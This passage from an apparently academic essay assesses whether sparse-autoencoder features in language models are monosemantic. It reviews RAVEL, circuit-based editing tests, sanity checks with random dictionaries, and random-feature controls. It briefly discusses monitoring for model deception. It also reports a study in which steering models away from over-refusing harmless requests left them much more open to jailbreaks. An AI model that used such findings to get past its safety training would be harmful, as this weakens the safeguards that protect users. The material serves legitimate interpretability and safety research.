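This objection is correct for the detection claim, but it weakens the case for using SAE features at all. Supervised probes detected the concepts better than SAE features did in Mueller and colleagues' experiment, so anyone who wants only a detector and has labelled examples should probably train a probe. SAE features can still reveal concepts nobody thought to label. The other main reason to prefer them is the hope that they correspond to something the model uses, which needs causal evidence. Monitoring can also require causal evidence. A feature might be active whenever a text mentions deception, whether or not the model is deceiving anyone, and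 the texts that activate it may not separate the two cases.

The objection from shared readers is that wide effects can be correct behaviour, and a test that penalises them would favour features that the model hardly uses. This seems right, but people could use it to excuse any failure, since almost any two concepts have some plausible connection. Each side effect therefore needs evidence from the tests of loss, training seeds and natural strength, which help to tell shared readers from interference. The objection also defends only the mechanism claim, because someone who steers the feature to get one change and gets three has the same problem whatever caused the other two.

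A different objection applies to side effects that come from superposition. Olah and colleagues call interference weights "essentially noise". Most of these weights should disappear if the model were expanded until features no longer had to share dimensions and then trained further, although they list several complications. Someone who wants to understand what a model has learned to do might therefore ignore interference weights. A feature whose only side effects came through them would then have one role in the model, plus some noise.

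Olah and colleagues think that researchers studying alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) can quite likely ignore interference weights, or at least that these weights matter much less than real ones. They are not fully convinced of this claim and say it "warrants serious scrutiny". They also mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

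Adversarial attacks suggest why interference can matter. Like steering, they can take the model outside the range where training has kept the interference weights harmless. Predictions of what steering a feature will do should therefore account for interference, even if it may be reasonable to leave it out of a description of the model's mechanisms.

These arguments support using steering precision to test the writing claim. For the mechanism claim, imprecise steering is evidence of a problem, but researchers have to rule out shared readers before counting it as a failure. Steering precision does not test the detection claim.

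### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity in a model's activations without changing the others. It covers five types of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), each with at least four attributes. The attributes of a city are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

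Suppose a researcher believes that a set of features represents a city's continent. The researcher records the values of those features while the model processes "Tokyo is a large city", then substitutes them while the model processes "Paris is in the continent of". If the model answers "Asia", the features represent the continent. The researcher makes the same substitution for "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

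Huang and colleagues turn this into two scores. For an attribute $A$, $\text{Cause}(A)$ is the share of prompts about $A$ for which the answer changes to the other entity's value. $\text{Iso}(A)$ is the share of prompts about the other attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is

$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\big].$$

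An edit that does nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, so it scores 0.5. An edit that replaces the model's entire representation of Paris with its representation of Tokyo also scores about 0.5. Useful scores therefore run from 0.5 to 1, and 0.72 is less than halfway from a useless edit to a perfect one.

Huang and colleagues substitute values that the features take on real text, because most conceivable interventions would set the activations to values that no input produces. They also test on entities and phrasings that were not used to select the features.

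One study compared several methods on Llama 2 7B, including SAEs, probes and principal component analysis. The most effective was the study's own method, multi-task distributed alignment search, which finds a suitable part of the activation space using examples of the edits it should and should not cause. The best method was therefore supervised for precision, unlike an SAE.

RAVEL tests monosemanticity only indirectly, because it scores a *set* of features. For example, the version in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* selected thousands of features per SAE. A set that large can change which country the model associates with a city, without changing the city's other attributes, even if every feature in the set has side effects, as long as those side effects cancel.

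RAVEL can also penalize an intervention for its legitimate consequences. If the model works out a city's continent from its country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia, but this would count as a failure. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some attributes may not be separable in the model, and regard evidence of this as an insight into how its knowledge is structured.

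### Testing interpretations on a known circuit

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) reduced the uncertainty about which concepts the model uses by studying a task that other researchers had already analysed in detail. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Earlier work had identified which attention heads detect the repeated name and which copy the other name to the output. It also indicated that three attributes matter: the name to predict, the repeated name and which of the two comes first.

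Makelov and colleagues used these attributes to build a dictionary with supervision, as a standard for the SAEs. The direction for each attribute value is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{A=v} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid A = v] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

To change the name from John to Mary, researchers subtract the direction for John and add the direction for Mary. An edit counts as accurate if the model's next token is the same as when they insert the activation from a real prompt containing the new name.

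For an SAE, they allowed at most two changes, typically removing one feature and adding another, and chose the features in two ways. The interpretation-agnostic method searched for the features that brought the activation closest to the one from the real prompt. The interpretation-aware method picked the features whose activity best matched the attribute values, as measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If a feature's interpretation matches its causal role, the interpretation-aware edits should work about as well as the interpretation-agnostic ones.

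Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the activation each edit removed, because an SAE could pass their test with one feature for each combination of the three attributes. Swapping one such feature for another would make the model give the right answer, but it would overwrite all the information about the prompt.

The basic ReLU SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Two newer types, gated and Top-K SAEs, came close to it, especially with interpretation-agnostic edits. So a single pair of features can sometimes edit one attribute almost as well as a dictionary built for the purpose, but they aren't always the features someone would choose by looking at activations.

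The conditions favoured the SAEs. Makelov and colleagues trained the successful ones on prompts from the task itself. The basic SAEs they trained on ordinary web text did even worse than the basic ones trained on the task. The Top-K SAEs had exactly three active features per activation, to match the three attributes. The method also requires someone to find the right attributes first, which is much harder for open-ended behaviour than for a fill-in-the-name task.

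### Whether passing shows anything

A test of precision is informative only if bad dictionaries fail it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs with parts that could learn little or nothing. One version kept the decoder directions at their random starting values. Another let them move, but only while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. A third kept the encoder vectors random.

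The table shows results for one type of SAE with 73,728 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy is how often a classifier correctly detects a concept from its most predictive feature alone, and guessing gives 0.5. The editing score comes from RAVEL.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
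| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the constrained SAEs match trained ones and that current metrics cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Their point is strong for probing, because with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will track a concept by chance. In an automated test of how well a feature's written label predicts its activations, the SAE with the nearly random decoder scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. A feature that seems to detect a concept cleanly is therefore weaker evidence of learned structure than it appears.

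The conclusion about editing depends on the nearly random decoder, which was less random than its name suggests. A decoder direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to that start, far more than two random directions typically have. Training could therefore align each decoder direction substantially with something useful. Korznikov and colleagues argue that such a direction has almost no chance of representing a given true feature, but their calculation requires a similarity of 0.8 with the feature, and an edit may work with much less.

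The dictionaries with completely fixed decoders lost most of the advantage. If 0.5 is the score for doing nothing, the trained SAE gained 0.22 and the fixed decoder gained about 0.05. Tightening the limit on movement from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.68, which suggests that even a small learned component helps. These results also reduce the apparent conflict with Makelov and colleagues, who found that an SAE with a fixed decoder did significantly worse in their editing test.

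In the other two settings that Korznikov and colleagues tested, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, trained and constrained SAEs all scored between about 0.48 and 0.53. An edit with no effect would score the same by RAVEL's definition, so the similar scores mean only that none of the SAEs edited much. Across all settings, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 20 of 30 editing comparisons and 21 of 30 probing comparisons, with three training runs each.

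The encoder result is harder to dismiss, because an SAE whose features fire according to random projections still scored 0.64, achieving about two thirds of the trained SAE's gain over doing nothing. RAVEL trains a mask to choose which features to transfer, and with thousands of features available, this supervised training can probably find a workable combination even in a poor dictionary. Makelov and colleagues' limit of two features leaves much less room for this, so a test with a similarly tight limit is more likely to reveal something about individual features.

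Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover known features from synthetic data. They built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and Top-K recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence for the mechanism claim. However, the directions are probably more crowded than in a real model. The most similar ones would have a cosine similarity of about 0.4, compared with 0.1 for as many random directions as the Gemma SAE has features.

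Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, compared selected features with random ones from the same dictionary. They looked for features that predict when Gemma 3 models with one and four billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. From about 81,000 candidates, they removed those that seemed to respond to artefacts such as the prompt's format or the answer letters and, of the rest, kept the 55 whose decoder directions pointed towards the right or the wrong answer. They drew the random features from those active on the same test questions.

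They ablated each feature, replaced it with its average value, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. They then measured the change in the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer. When they intervened on the words of the question or the answer options, the selected features changed the margin by an average of 0.187 in absolute value, and random active features changed it by 0.146. The difference is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.067), but on average the random features had 78% of the effect of features that had survived several rounds of selection.

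At the last token of the prompt, the random features had a larger effect (0.237) than the selected features (0.154). The researchers had not matched the two groups for edit size, and after they adjusted for it statistically, the selected features kept their advantage only for edits to the answer options. Wrong answers became right in only 0.19% of attempts with selected features and 0.06% with random ones.

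This study measured only one outcome, so it tests whether features matter, not whether their effects are precise. But it shows how large an effect to expect from a randomly chosen feature. If a researcher steers a "science" feature and the science score rises by 0.187, the result means little until we know how much steering other active features changes the same score.

A comparison in the same paper shows that large effects can also mislead. Features chosen by an existing method for detecting errors moved the margin by 1.76 on average at the last token, roughly seven times as much as the random ones. But 95.5% of the features that method relied on failed the check for artefacts, and they corrected errors no more reliably. They were also typically active on 58% of examples, versus about 0.1% for the others. A feature that is nearly always on may strongly affect the answer without representing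 anything specific about it.

### What a fair test needs

Researchers should keep interventions within the feature's natural range, either by ablating it where it is active or by swapping in a value that it takes on another real text. Side effects that appear only at several times its maximum activation should not count against the claim that the feature is monosemantic.

A test of steering precision should measure several outcome concepts, some close to the target and some unrelated. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) examined twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight checked whether steering preserves general abilities such as fluency or exam accuracy, and two checked related behaviours, one of them only partly. None checked whether the related behaviours survive unusual or hostile inputs.

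The last check changed Goyal and Daumé's own results. They steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The models kept their general abilities and still refused harmful requests asked directly, but they became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The experiments used directions learned from labelled examples, not SAE features, but nothing about SAE steering makes such hidden side effects less likely.

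Counting every change as a side effect would still punish features for legitimate consequences. A possible correction is to measure what happens when the concept changes in the text itself. If rewriting news articles as science raises the log-odds of science by $\Delta_i^{\text{text}}$ and those of another concept $j$ by $\Delta_j^{\text{text}}$, the excess effect of steering on $j$ is

$$\text{excess}_j = \Delta_j^{\text{steer}} - \frac{\Delta_i^{\text{steer}}}{\Delta_i^{\text{text}}}\,\Delta_j^{\text{text}}.$$

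Suppose that rewriting a text raises its science score by 4 and its passive-voice score by 1. If steering raises the science score by 2, we would expect it to raise the passive-voice score by 0.5. A rise of 0.5 would not count as a side effect, while a rise of 1.5 would leave an excess of 1. Makelov and colleagues used a similar standard when they compared their edits with activations from real prompts. The correction works only if the rewriting changes nothing except the concept and its natural consequences, which is hard to guarantee.

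Random features used as controls should be active on the same texts as the tested features, about as often, and the edits should be the same size. A second control should use directions that resemble the model's real activations, because uniformly random directions have unusually weak effects. As a third control, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training an SAE with frozen random parts on the same data as any new type of SAE, then comparing the two on each metric instead of giving a single pass-or-fail verdict.

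The test should cover several kinds of prompt, because a feature's effect can vary between them. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed the prompt's format or the order of the options, selected features did not push the answer in a more consistent direction than random ones. In only 51.8% of cases, the change in the margin grew steadily as they raised a feature's activation further.

**No dependence on the label.** If the test takes its target from the label, a wrong label makes a precise feature look imprecise. Instead, one can measure how concentrated the changes are. Let $p_j$ be the share of the total absolute change that falls on concept $j$, out of $n$ unrelated concepts. Then

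$$C = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

is 1 if the feature changes a single concept and 0 if it changes all of them equally. This is the same kind of calculation that Mueller and colleagues applied to activations, applied to effects. With four concepts and shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, $C$ is 0.58. The feature that fires on business competition and promotes talk of war could score highly on this measure despite its misleading label.

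None of the studies described so far meets all five requirements. Mueller and colleagues measured several known concepts but steered far above the natural range. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* used natural strengths and many contexts but measured shifts in logits rather than concepts. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used random controls and varied prompts but measured only one outcome. RAVEL uses natural values and several attributes but scores sets of features rather than individual ones. A complete test would need many runs per feature, so it is practical for the features that researchers plan to rely on but probably not for a whole dictionary.

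### Verdicts for each combination

The table combines the results of such a test with evidence about when the feature is active. It applies only if both kinds of evidence have passed comparison with random controls. If nobody has measured a feature's effects, it does not belong in any row, and we can say at most what it detects.

| Activation | Effect | Verdict | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
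| Clean | Clean | The detection and writing claims both hold, so "monosemantic" needs no qualification. The mechanism claim also needs evidence that the model uses the feature at its natural strength. | The Chinese-text feature in the one-layer transformer, judging only by its direct effects on output tokens |
| Clean | Unclean | Only the detection claim holds. The feature is monosemantic in activation and can serve for monitoring text, but not for precise steering. The mechanism claim may survive if the extra effects come from shared readers. | The science features that Mueller and colleagues steered |
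| Unclean | Clean | The writing claim holds. The feature can serve for steering, and its label should describe its effect. Its activity is poor evidence that the concept is present in the text. | The "reputation" feature in Gemma-2-9B |
| Unclean | Unclean | None of the claims has support, and the feature is probably polysemantic. The exception is a feature with one abstract operation that nobody has yet recognised. | The addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, before researchers noticed that its contexts all involved the same sum |
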